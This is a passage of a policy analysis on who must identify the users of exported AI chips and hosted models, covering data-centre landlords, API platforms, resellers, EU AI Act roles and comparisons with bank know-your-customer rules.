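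The rule also relied on ownership in its exception for shipments to allied countries, where the "ultimate consignee" was the firm that owned the chips, instead of the principal party that received them. That suited BIS's limits on how much computing power each company could install in each country, since every chip has an owner. But it was a poor way to find users, so BIS put conditions on the owner. Before shipment, for example, the owner had to agree not to rent out the chips for training the most advanced closed models for companies from outside the allied group unless BIS gave permission.

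Katten confirms that BIS ended these data-centre authorisations when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

### Duties adopted or proposed since 2025

The main operator duty now in force comes from the 2026 remote access rule, which requires a licence when a data centre's change of customers amounts to a transfer. Licensing policy for chips going directly to China or Macau adds a narrower duty. Under a BIS rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, one condition is that the ultimate consignee will use rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. This duty falls on the consignee, and the exporter must establish that the consignee will meet it.

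The United States also reached agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 that included security and reporting requirements for selected end users, according to Greenberg Traurig's advisory on Mondaq. The same advisory describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would have BIS require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in 2026. Tracking could show that a chip had left the landlord's building, but not that a new customer had started using it from abroad.

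Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The announcement does not settle which firm at a shared site would have to file. The disclosures would help officials find large clusters, but officials would still have to ask someone else about the users.

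### Should a passive landlord have a duty?

A data center's landlord is easy to find and cannot easily relocate. If a tenant is a shell company registered abroad, the landlord may be the only firm at the site that local officials can question. It knows who signed the lease and how much power the tenant draws, and it can let inspectors in. Identifying a handful of tenants takes much less work than checking thousands of cloud accounts.

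Greenberg Traurig adds that US export controls apply to the chips themselves, so a foreign operator may be liable if restricted chips or sanctioned users are in its facility, even through a sub-tenant. Going ahead with a transaction while knowing that someone has broken the export rules is also a violation, so a landlord that learns of a tenant's violation and renews the lease could already be at risk.

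That liability gives a landlord a reason not to ask questions, since the answers might give it the knowledge that makes it liable. A clear duty to ask would reduce this incentive. It would also make clear where a landlord's responsibility stops, which the general rule on knowledge does not.

The case against requiring landlords to report users is that landlords are too far removed from them. A landlord can observe only a limited amount, so it would have to demand its tenants' customer lists, which tenants have commercial and legal reasons to withhold. Its only remedy would be to cut the power to a cloud company's racks, which would shut out every customer on them, such as a hospital, along with the suspect. Fear of penalties could also lead landlords to refuse small cloud companies and favour the largest ones, whose lawyers can offer better guarantees. Officials would receive several reports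 about the same site, most of them second-hand.

These objections are strong against making a landlord identify users, but much weaker against requiring it to identify its own tenants, record roughly what equipment they bring, and answer official requests. A landlord can do all of that from its leases and what it sees arrive at its loading dock. Even without a new law, lenders may require landlords to question their tenants. Katten advises those who finance data centres to add export-control checks to their underwriting and to tighten the related loan terms.

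### The Japanese landlord and the US cloud company

In the hypothetical chain, nearly every test leads to the cloud company:

| Test | Japanese landlord | US cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Title to the chips | No | Yes |
| Possession | Arguable, since the servers are in its building | Yes |
| Operational control | No | Yes |
| Power to grant access | Only to the building | Yes, though the reseller issues the start-up's logins |
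| Receipt of payment | Yes, as rent | Yes, from the reseller |

A landlord that leases space does not seem to need a licence after a change of use, because it does not choose who rents the chips. National Law Review includes the "owner" in its list of parties that may need one, and the landlord owns the data centre if that means the building. But the list ends with any "other party making the transfer", which suggests that an owner needs a licence only if it makes the transfer. Jones Day's summary supports this reading, since it puts the duty on whoever uses or transfers the items to provide the computing power.

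The older measures would have produced little information about this site. Its 1,000 chips amount to less than a twentieth of the cluster threshold in SB 1047 and the September 2024 proposal. If the site had 25,000 B200 chips, the proposal would have required the cloud company to report it to BIS, but not the landlord, which is not a US person. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the supplier could have shipped the chips to Japan without a licence once the cloud company certified how it would use them. The supplier would have had to send that certificate to BIS only if the cloud company's total reached 253 million TPP, about 7,000 B200 chips.

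If the cloud company sold its servers to a Japanese leasing company and leased them back, title would pass to the leasing company, but the cloud company would keep the same staff, accounts and customers. A test based on title would make the leasing company responsible for identifying the reseller, with which it has no contract, while a test based on who operates the servers would leave that duty with the cloud company.

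## API platforms and firms that host models

A firm that runs servers can usually tell which customer is using which machine. It can no longer tell who is using each machine when a customer loads a model onto rented servers and sells the model's answers. The buyers of those answers send prompts (the text or other material that a model responds to) and never log in to a machine. One chip may serve hundreds of buyers within a minute, and a buyer's next prompt may go to a different building.

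Customers who buy a model's answers through an API have no contract for computing power, and export law may not treat them as end users of the chips. A Chinese company that is not allowed to rent 400 B200 chips could therefore still use them indirectly by paying for answers from a model that runs on them.

### Whether answers from a model count as infrastructure

The identification duties in the 2024 proposed cloud rule apply only to IaaS. To count as IaaS, a service must give the buyer basic computing resources and, in the text that AGORA reproduces, let the buyer run software "that is not predefined". An ordinary API arguably meets the first condition, since the buyer is paying for processing, but it fails the second because the seller has already chosen the model and the software around it.

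The definition includes "managed" products, in which the seller handles some of the configuration or maintenance. A managed product must still let buyers run their own software, which an API platform that sells only a model's answers does not do. Many platforms now sell other products too, and some of these come much closer to meeting the definition.

| What the platform sells | What the buyer can run | IaaS under the 2024 proposal? |
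|---|---|---|
| Answers from a fixed model | Nothing of its own | No |
| Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on the buyer's data | The platform's training software | Probably not |
| Hosting for a model that the buyer uploads | Its own model, sometimes with its own code | Probably, if it can add code |
| A model with a tool that runs programs | Programs that the buyer or the model writes | Arguable |

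The last row is the hardest to classify. Some model services give the model a small virtual computer on which it can run code, and a buyer can ask it to run a particular program. The buyer is then running software that isn't predefined, on processing power that the platform supplies. But unlike typical IaaS customers under the proposal, the buyer doesn't control the operating system, and the platform may limit the session to a few minutes. BIS would probably have had to settle this in guidance, since a broad reading would have brought most large model services under the rule.

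Suppose a Singapore API platform replaces the Singapore reseller in the hypothetical chain and rents the 400 chips in Japan. The US cloud company would identify the platform and its beneficial owners, but the platform would not be a foreign reseller because it does not pass on an IaaS product. Nobody would have to identify the platform's buyers, even if one of them was the Chinese parent and used most of the capacity.

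The training reports in the same proposal could have covered slightly more activity. AGORA's text defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which is broad enough to include fine-tuning. If the platform fine-tuned a very large model for a Chinese client on the US cloud company's chips, the transaction would be for a foreign person and might need a report. The definitions do not make clear whether a little extra training on a model that is already large enough would count. The need for a report would also depend on whether the platform or the cloud company knew what the work was.

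### "Providing" a model to a restricted company

The 2026 remote access rule does not exclude API platforms through a definition of IaaS. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not define "remote access" either. The rule applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" a company from a restricted country. BIS mentions both training and running advanced models among the uses it wants to prevent, so a service that only answers prompts is not exempt merely because it trains no models.

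According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the preamble covers a data centre whose customer is not itself restricted but trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to that company. The first two activities involve work for a particular client, but the third could describe nearly every commercial model developer with a Chinese-owned customer.

"Providing" a model can mean at least three things in practice:

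- **Handing over the weights.** The restricted company gets a copy of the model and runs it on its own machines.
- **Running a dedicated copy.** The developer sets chips aside to run the model for that company alone.
- **Selling shared access.** The company sends prompts to the same service as everyone else.

A dedicated copy of a model is the easiest case. If a developer sets aside 400 B200 chips in Japan to answer a Chinese bank's prompts, the data centre provides 14.4 million aggregate TPP for the bank. The bank benefits from those chips whether or not its staff can log in to them.

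Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed the export classification for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, so the classification no longer restricts transfers. But on a literal reading of the preamble, a developer that hands over weights has "provided" a model, and the data centre where it rents chips might need a licence. Suppose a French developer trains a model in Norway and publishes its weights, and a Chinese company downloads them. If that made the Norwegian data centre's computing power "for" the Chinese company, every foreign data centre that served an open-weight developer could need a licence. BIS is unlikely to have meant this. The result is avoided on a narrower reading, where computing power is "for" a restricted company only if the developer uses the chips for that company's benefit.

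BIS has not said how to count computing power when customers share the same chips. Suppose a developer runs its model on 2,000 B200 chips in Japan, or 72 million aggregate TPP, and a Chinese company sends 1 percent of the prompts. If only the company's share counts, the total is 720,000 TPP, far below the threshold, and the company would need about a sixth of the developer's traffic to cross it. If every chip that might answer the company's next prompt counts, the total is all 72 million TPP, and a single prompt would be enough to cross the threshold.

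The share method fits the rule's aim better, because the company cannot get 2,000 chips' worth of work by sending a few prompts. The wording gives the other method some support, since the threshold applies to the power that a data centre gives access to, regardless of use over time. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year. This is practical evidence for a narrow reading, because the figure would be surprisingly low if every large model service with a Chinese-owned customer had to apply.

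The knowledge of the developer and its data centre also matters. A data centre can ask an API platform whether it has restricted customers, but even an honest platform with a million accounts may only be able to give the countries its customers entered at sign-up. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that a data centre's customers may have to change the terms of service they offer their customers. For an API platform, that could mean asking every business buyer where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

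The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a developer can reduce its risk by sending restricted companies' prompts to machines there. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify its position on these data centres.

The exclusion for commercial recommender systems may cover a Chinese online shop that buys only product rankings. Katten warns that this exclusion is less certain than it looks, because the preamble separately says that operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence.

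China has proposed a different boundary for its own technology. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the controls would cover transferring a model or installing it on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. This distinction is close to BIS's older position on rented computing capacity.

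### Three ways to sell the same model

The rules don't settle much of this, so what anyone can learn about a model's users depends largely on commercial terms. A developer may sell access itself, list its model in a large cloud company's marketplace, or sell through a gateway that forwards requests to many models.

When a developer sells its own API, the buyer opens an account with the developer. The cloud company that owns the servers normally has no account for the buyer. The developer receives the prompts and can keep them for a time unless it has agreed otherwise. OpenAI's published policy in 2025 was to keep API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though some approved customers were exempt.

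Many API buyers are software companies that have their own users. OpenAI's business terms make the customer responsible for what its end users do and forbid buying or selling API keys, the secret codes that give access to an account. OpenAI has also asked customers to label each request with an ID that stays the same for each user and preferably does not reveal the user's name. If one user of a homework app repeatedly asks for malware, OpenAI can then link the requests and act against that user without closing the app's account. It would still need the app company to identify the user.

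Marketplaces can reverse these positions. Customers of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's marketplace for models, use their AWS accounts. AWS said in 2025 that it ran developers' models in accounts it controlled and that the developers could not see customers' prompts. Anthropic, which sells its Claude models on Bedrock, therefore could not read what customers there asked Claude. But AWS required new Claude customers to describe their company and intended use, and it shared those details with Anthropic.

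When Microsoft added Claude to Foundry, a similar catalogue, in November 2025, Anthropic ran the models on its own infrastructure, while Microsoft handled access and billing. A buyer might see little difference between AWS's catalogue and Foundry, but an investigator would have to request prompts from AWS for the first and from Anthropic for the second.

A gateway gives its customer one account and one bill for models from many firms. OpenRouter, a well-known gateway, can send a request to the model's developer or to a cloud company that hosts the model, depending on price and availability. The firm that runs the model normally receives the request under OpenRouter's account, not the customer's. OpenRouter's published policy has been to store prompts only if the customer opts in, although it keeps records such as the time and length of each request. Each host applies its own retention policy.

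The gateway can thus identify the customer but may not have the prompts, which the host may hold without knowing who sent them. If the gateway spreads a customer's requests over three hosts, each host sees only part of the activity. OpenRouter lets customers supply their own API keys, in which case the host also knows the account holder.

| Arrangement | Who holds the buyer's account | Who can read the prompts | Who could name the buyer |
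|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Marketplace, cloud company runs the model | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, and the developer if it receives customer details |
| Marketplace, developer runs the model | Cloud company | Developer | Cloud company, and the developer if it receives customer details |
| Gateway using its own account | Gateway | Gateway in passing, and the host | Gateway |
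| Gateway using the buyer's key | Gateway and host | Gateway in passing, and the host | Both |

The last column shows only which firms could give a name. If the buyer is the Singapore start-up, each of those firms would name a Singapore company, and would know about its Chinese parent only if the firm had asked.

### What developers check by choice

Some developers do ask about their customers, under policies that go beyond any US duty on model services. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to cover a customer's ownership as well as its location. It barred companies controlled by organisations from places where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ban includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can oblige firms to share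 data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could use its models to help their parents build competing ones.

Anthropic's test differs from the one in the 2026 remote access rule. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30 percent of the Singapore start-up, and its founders own the rest. Anthropic's policy excludes the start-up because Chinese companies together own 60 percent. But the start-up may have no single ultimate parent, so if its headquarters are in Singapore, it may fall outside BIS's test. In the original chain, where one Chinese parent controls the start-up, both tests exclude it.

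A policy based on ownership works only if the seller knows who owns its customers. Most small buyers sign up online with an e-mail address and a payment card, and a card does not show who owns the company. Anthropic can ask for more information or investigate a suspicious account, but it has not claimed to check the ownership of every customer.

OpenAI focused more on identifying a person. In April 2025 it began requiring organisations that wanted certain advanced models through its API to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document from someone in the organisation. The document had to come from a country where OpenAI offers its service, and it could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. In 2026 Anthropic also began asking some Claude users for identity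 documents.

The limit of one organisation per identity document makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. But the person who shows a passport may be an employee with no stake in the company, or someone paid to lend their name. This verification gives investigators a person to question, but it doesn't establish who owns the company.

These checks are voluntary, and each developer can change them or apply them to only some products. They also do not require developers to report anything to a government. A developer that finds a Chinese-owned customer can just close the account, and the customer may then move to another developer, a marketplace or a gateway.

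### Copying through intermediary accounts

The companies have described how determined buyers get past such checks to copy their models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI object when competitors distill their models without permission, and both companies' terms forbid using outputs to build competing models.

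In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It claimed that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic said that because it does not sell Claude in China, the developers had used commercial proxy services that resell access. It said one such network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

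Those figures come to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy office could generate in a few weeks. A developer that looked at each account separately would have had little reason to suspect most of them, so it had to notice that many accounts were behaving alike.

The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used third-party routers to hide the source of their requests. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic claimed to have disrupted further unauthorised distillation, which it attributed to several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI reported disrupting an effort to obtain its models' protected reasoning, and traced some of it to people with ties to Moonshot.

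These are all companies' claims about their competitors, and outsiders cannot easily check how the companies attributed the accounts. Moonshot had previously told Chinese media that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. Even if Anthropic counted the exchanges correctly, the number does not show how much the copied outputs improved anyone's model.

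The proxy services are in effect resellers. The developer sees a false or borrowed account, while the proxy knows who is paying it. Unlike with the Singapore reseller, the developer never agreed to the resale, so it has no contract that entitles it to the proxy's customer list. Requiring developers to report account holders would produce thousands of false names. The proxies could be required to report their customers instead, which would put the duty on the right firms, but they already break the developers' terms and many may be outside the United States.

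The remote access rule does little to prevent a company from copying a model through an API, because producing the answers may take few chips. The company does need chips to train its own model on those answers, and the rule can apply if it rents them abroad in large numbers. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA he expects measures against distillation to affect certain Chinese developers sooner, because they apply to the later refinement of a model. He expects limits on rented compute to matter more for the large first training runs behind flagship models.

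### Roles under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties to almost every commercial firm that builds, adapts or uses an AI system. Its detailed set of roles is meant to make products safe, so a firm's role depends mostly on what it does with the AI and little on who its customers are.

A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks), or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. A downstream provider builds an AI system that includes a model, whether its own or another firm's. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A firm does not take on any of these roles just by renting out chips.

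For example, an American developer sells API access to its model. A company in Lisbon uses the API to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a Dutch employer buys the tool. The American firm is the provider of the model, the Lisbon company is a downstream provider, and the employer is a deployer. The Act classes screening job applicants as high-risk, so the Lisbon company must also meet the heavier duties for high-risk systems once they apply.

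A firm can move from one role to another. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

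The Dutch employer could become a provider by the third route if it bought a general office assistant and set it up to rank job applicants.

A separate test applies to firms that modify a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the cutoff is 10²⁴ operations. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the threshold that applies to that class of model. Ordinary fine-tuning by an API customer uses far less, so the customer usually remains a downstream provider. A firm that exceeds the cutoff has a model provider's duties only for its modification. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

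The Act does not require anyone to report who the users of a model or of computing power are. It does contain several duties to report other things:

| Who reports | What it reports | Does the report identify users? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | That the model has met the threshold, within two weeks | No |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Only if a user's identity is relevant to the incident |
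| Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incidents | Only if a user's identity is relevant to the incident |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incidents, to the provider and the authorities | It identifies itself |
| Public body that deploys certain high-risk systems | Its use of the system, in an EU database | It identifies itself |

Deployers of high-risk systems must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The logs could help an investigator who already knows which deployer to ask, but nobody routinely sends them to the authorities.

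User numbers matter only when the Commission decides whether a model has systemic risk. It can then consider how many registered users the model has, and it presumes a large effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. The Commission may therefore need a developer's count of its business customers, which is much less information than a list of them.

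A model provider must give downstream providers documentation on what its model can do and how they may use it. Downstream providers have no matching duty to tell the model provider who their customers are, which is the information a search for users would need. In the example, the American developer must explain its model to the Lisbon company but may never learn that the Dutch employer exists.

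## How banks treat the customers of their customers

A bank that holds an account for a lawyer, a broker or a foreign bank is in much the same position as a model developer whose API customers have customers of their own. The money in the account belongs to people the bank has never met. US regulators have worked on this problem for decades, and the KYC duties proposed for compute come from their rules.

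The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers the American rules against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards that most countries write into law.

### Whose identity a bank must check

FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions* defines a customer, for a bank's identification duty, as "a person that opens a new account". The definition leaves out financial institutions that a US federal regulator supervises, and people who already have an account if the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are.

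Under eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must get a customer's name, address and identification number, and a date of birth for an individual, before it opens an account. A foreign customer can give a passport number, which BIS left out of its 2024 proposed cloud rule. The bank has a "reasonable time" after opening the account to verify the customer's identity. It must keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes, compared with two years in the cloud proposal.

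When one person acts for another, the bank has to decide which of them is its customer. The *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, from FinCEN and the banking agencies, works through several cases. If someone with a power of attorney opens an account for a competent adult, the customer is the adult. If a bank buys existing loans from a car dealer, it does not have to identify the borrowers. If the bank lends the money itself and uses the dealer as its agent, it must make sure the dealer carries out the bank's identity checks. An independent reseller of compute differs from a cloud provider's sales agent in the same way.

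The guidance also covers banks that process or store data for others. Those services are generally not an "account" when a bank sells them alone, so a bank that rented out servers would not have to identify the renters under this rule.

### One account for many people

A bank does not have to "look through trust, escrow, or similar accounts" to verify the people who benefit from them. If an estate agent opens an account to hold house buyers' deposits, the estate agent is the customer. Employees in a company pension or share plan are not the bank's customers, even if a sub-account is in an employee's name, because the employer started the relationship. If the bank considers such an account risky, it may need information about whoever controls it, such as the people who can sign for it.

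An omnibus account is a single account in which an intermediary, often a broker, holds the assets of many clients. Under guidance that the Treasury and the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission issued in October 2003, the intermediary is the securities firm's customer, even if the firm has some details about the clients, provided that the intermediary starts every transaction and the clients have no direct control over the account. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) extended this approach to ownership checks, so the firm asks who owns the intermediary, not who owns its clients.

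Banks must identify the holders of some prepaid cards, even when the card company keeps all its cardholders' money in one pooled account under its own name at the bank that issues the cards. Under guidance that the federal banking agencies and FinCEN issued in March 2016, a cardholder who can add money to the card, or borrow with it, is the bank's own customer. The guidance treats the card company as the bank's agent for identifying these cardholders. The bank doesn't have to identify the holder of a gift card that can't be reloaded.

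Under both sets of guidance, a client who can operate the account directly may become the bank's customer, but one who can only instruct the intermediary does not.

### Relying on another firm's checks

A bank can leave its checks to an agent or rely on another financial institution. If an agent does the checks badly, the bank is responsible. If the bank relies on another institution, it can avoid that responsibility, but only on three conditions:

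- The reliance is reasonable in the circumstances.
- The other institution must itself run an anti-money-laundering programme and have a US federal regulator, such as the Federal Reserve or the SEC.
- It signs a contract to certify every year that its programme is in place and that it will carry out the specified checks.

When the agencies issued the identification rule in 2003, the U.S. Treasury explained that a bank that met these conditions would not be responsible for the other institution's failures. The bank is still responsible for any work it did not hand over, such as keeping records.

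Unlike the US rule, the FATF's Recommendation 17 leaves final responsibility with the institution that relies on another firm to check customers. It must get the identification data immediately and be able to get copies of the documents without delay. In return, the FATF allows reliance on foreign firms if their home country supervises them properly. The US rule excludes a bank that operates only in Singapore, however carefully it checks its customers, because it has no US regulator.

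Reliance does little to identify a customer's customers, because it applies only when both institutions have the same person as a customer. If a broker opens an omnibus account for its clients at a New York bank, the clients are not the bank's customers, so the bank has no checks on them to share.

### The people who own a company

Until May 2018, US banks had no general duty to find out who owned the companies that opened accounts with them. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explains the two tests that now determine a company's beneficial owners (CDD stands for customer due diligence). Under the ownership test, the bank identifies every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of the company. Under the control test, it identifies one individual with significant responsibility for managing the company, such as the chief executive. A company therefore has between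 one and five beneficial owners.

FinCEN gives an example with two layers of ownership. Companies A and B each own half of the customer. Allan owns 60 percent of Company A, which gives him 30 percent of the customer, so he is a beneficial owner. Betty owns the other 40 percent of Company A and a third of Company B, which give her 20 percent and 16⅔ percent of the customer. Neither stake reaches the threshold alone, but together they do, so she is also a beneficial owner. Carl and Diane each own a third of Company B and nothing else, so the bank does not have to identify them.

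The bank must check Allan's identity, but it may accept the customer's word that he owns 30 percent unless it knows facts that cast doubt on that claim. FinCEN does not allow a company to name a nominee in place of its real owner, but a dishonest company may do so anyway, and the bank may have no reason to suspect it.

The tests also miss some corporate parents. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* does not require a bank to name any individual for a stake of 25 percent or more in the customer if the stake's owner is a company with SEC-registered shares. If the Singapore start-up's Chinese parent has such shares, a bank could satisfy both tests by recording only the start-up's manager in Singapore, and an export official would learn nothing about the parent from that record.

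FinCEN relaxed the timing of these checks in 2026 but did not change the tests. Banks previously had to repeat the checks every time a company opened another account. A FinCEN order of 13 February 2026 limits them to the company's first account, cases where the bank has reason to doubt the information it holds, and reviews that the bank's own risk procedures call for. In November FinCEN proposed to write this into the regulation. The proposal would keep the 25 percent and control tests, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026). It is not yet in force, and comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026).

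The government's own register of owners has shrunk much more. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN. Mondaq's *The Final Chapter* (2026) estimates that about 32 million companies had this duty until March 2025, when FinCEN exempted domestic companies and left about 20,000 foreign ones. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the data US persons had already reported. Banks must still do their own checks. The Singapore start-up would appear in the register only if it had registered to do business in the United States.

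### Banks behind foreign banks

A correspondent account is an account that one bank holds for another, usually so that the second bank's customers can make payments in a foreign currency. If the second bank lets other banks use the account, those banks are "nested" behind it. A payment from a small bank's customer can then pass through New York under the name of a larger bank.

Section 1010.610 of the Treasury's regulations requires US banks to assess the risk of each foreign bank's account. They consider the foreign bank's business, what it will use the account for, and how well its home country supervises it. US banks have stricter duties for certain foreign banks, such as those with an offshore licence that bars them from serving local residents. The US bank must find out whether other banks use the account through such a bank and take reasonable steps to assess the risk they pose, which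 may include learning their names. If the foreign bank's shares do not trade publicly, the US bank must also identify anyone who owns 10 percent or more of it.

Even these duties normally cover only the nested banks, not their customers. Under the FATF's 2016 guidance on correspondent banking, a bank is likewise not expected to check its foreign client's individual customers.

Banks face stricter rules for payable-through accounts, because the foreign bank's customers can write cheques on them or order payments from them directly. Under the FATF's Recommendation 13, the bank that provides the account must be satisfied that the foreign bank has checked every customer with direct access and can supply the results on request. For the riskier foreign banks, US banks must obtain the identity of anyone authorized to direct transactions through the account.

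The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 also lets the Treasury or the Attorney General subpoena records directly from any foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the subpoena in court, officials can notify the US bank holding the account, which must then close it within ten business days. Most foreign banks need access to dollar payments, so they have a strong reason to comply even where a US court could not enforce its order.

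### Information that travels with a payment

The travel rule, which dates from 1996, requires each bank in a chain of payments to pass information about the payment to the next. For a transfer of $3,000 or more, the sender's bank must include the sender's name, address and account number, the amount, the date, the recipient's bank, and any details it has received about the recipient. Every bank in the middle must forward what it receives.

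A bank in the middle of a transfer does not have to find missing information, and it does not check the sender's identity again. It can keep the names for investigators and compare them with sanctions lists. The quality of the information therefore depends on the first bank.

The Singapore start-up pays the reseller $2.60 per chip per hour for 400 chips, or $1,040 an hour. If it pays weekly, each transfer is $174,720, far above the threshold. If the payment is in dollars and passes through New York, the US bank there sees the names of the start-up and the reseller but not the Chinese parent, because the rule covers the sender and not its owners.

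The FATF's Recommendation 16 sets a lower threshold for cross-border payments, 1,000 dollars or euros. The FATF also expects intermediary banks to look for missing information and decide when to reject a transfer. It revised the recommendation in June 2025 to make the required information more uniform, and the changes are due to take effect by the end of 2030.

### Four ways to deal with a reseller

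These rules offer four ways for the US cloud company to deal with the Singapore reseller:

| Approach | Where banks use it | What the cloud company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the intermediary as the customer | Escrow and omnibus accounts | Identify the reseller and its owners only |
| Rely on the intermediary | Customers that two regulated institutions share | Accept the reseller's checks on the start-up |
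| Look through the intermediary | Reloadable prepaid cards, and owners of company customers | Identify the start-up itself |
| Make the intermediary pass data along | Travel rule | Receive the start-up's details with each order for chips |

Treating the reseller as the customer is the cheapest approach and matches most cloud companies' existing account records. But banks treat an intermediary as the customer mainly when its clients cannot operate the account themselves. The start-up logs in to the cloud company's machines, chooses what to run and can use all 400 chips without asking the reseller. It resembles the holder of a reloadable card, or a customer with access to a payable-through account, much more than a house buyer whose deposit is in escrow. By the banks' reasoning, the cloud company should identify the start-up, or at least be able to get its details on request.

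The API platform is different because its buyers don't control the machines. By analogy with an omnibus account, the platform would be the cloud company's only customer. The analogy doesn't settle whether the platform should identify its own buyers, as a broker must identify its clients.

Reliance would suit programmes in which the user has accounts with both the cloud provider and the reseller, because the two companies share a customer. It would not work under the US conditions, since a compute reseller has no federal regulator. A government could accept a private audit in place of federal regulation, or follow the FATF and leave the cloud provider liable for the reseller's mistakes.

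Passing data along would suit longer chains. If a second reseller in Malaysia stood between the Singapore firm and the start-up, each reseller would forward the start-up's details, so the cloud company would not need a contract with every firm. The details would have to include the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, which banks do not send with payments. Banks also use standard message formats, while cloud companies have no common format for describing a user.

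The 2024 proposed cloud rule came closest to the treatment of correspondent accounts. The cloud company would have overseen the foreign reseller's customer identification programme, but would not normally have learned the names of the reseller's customers. The proposal had no equivalent of the power to subpoena foreign banks' records.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank can treat another bank as its customer because regulators supervise that bank. Banks need a licence, and US examiners visit them regularly. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the examiners' manual for the Bank Secrecy Act, sets out the identifying information that examiners expect to find. Recording an escrow agent's name may be enough because an investigator can then consult the agent's records. No US agency licenses or examines compute resellers, and a firm can start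 reselling with little more than a website and an account. If a cloud company records only a reseller's name, the reseller may have no reliable records for an investigator to consult.

Banks must monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions (eCFR). Federal law protects them from lawsuits over those reports and forbids them to tell the customer. The federal appeals court in Atlanta has required a good-faith suspicion for this protection, while the one in Boston has held that the statute contains no such condition.

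A cloud company has no equivalent general protection. The Stored Communications Act limits what companies offering computing services to the public may voluntarily tell the government about their customers, with exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the company's own service. A US law requiring reports could remove that obstacle, but it would not protect the Singapore reseller from claims under Singapore's data-protection law or by a customer whose contract promised confidentiality.

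A bank may verify a customer after opening the account, partly because it can still freeze the money or trace it later. But nobody can take back compute that a customer has already used. A start-up that rents 400 chips for a month could finish training a model before a slow check revealed its parent company. Export officials therefore have more reason than bank regulators to require verification before access begins.

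The 25 percent test also differs from the remote access rule because it identifies individuals rather than the headquarters of a parent company. A compute rule could use the banks' method of tracing ownership stakes through layers of companies, but it would need to record those companies as well as the individuals at the end.

### What bank reporting costs and yields

A 2020 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the direct costs of these duties at 11 banks ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million in 2018. These costs were about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, and the figures cover all anti-money-laundering work, including monitoring and reports. Still, a small reseller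 would probably also spend a larger share of its budget on compliance than a large one, because much of the cost of a compliance programme does not depend on how many customers a firm has.

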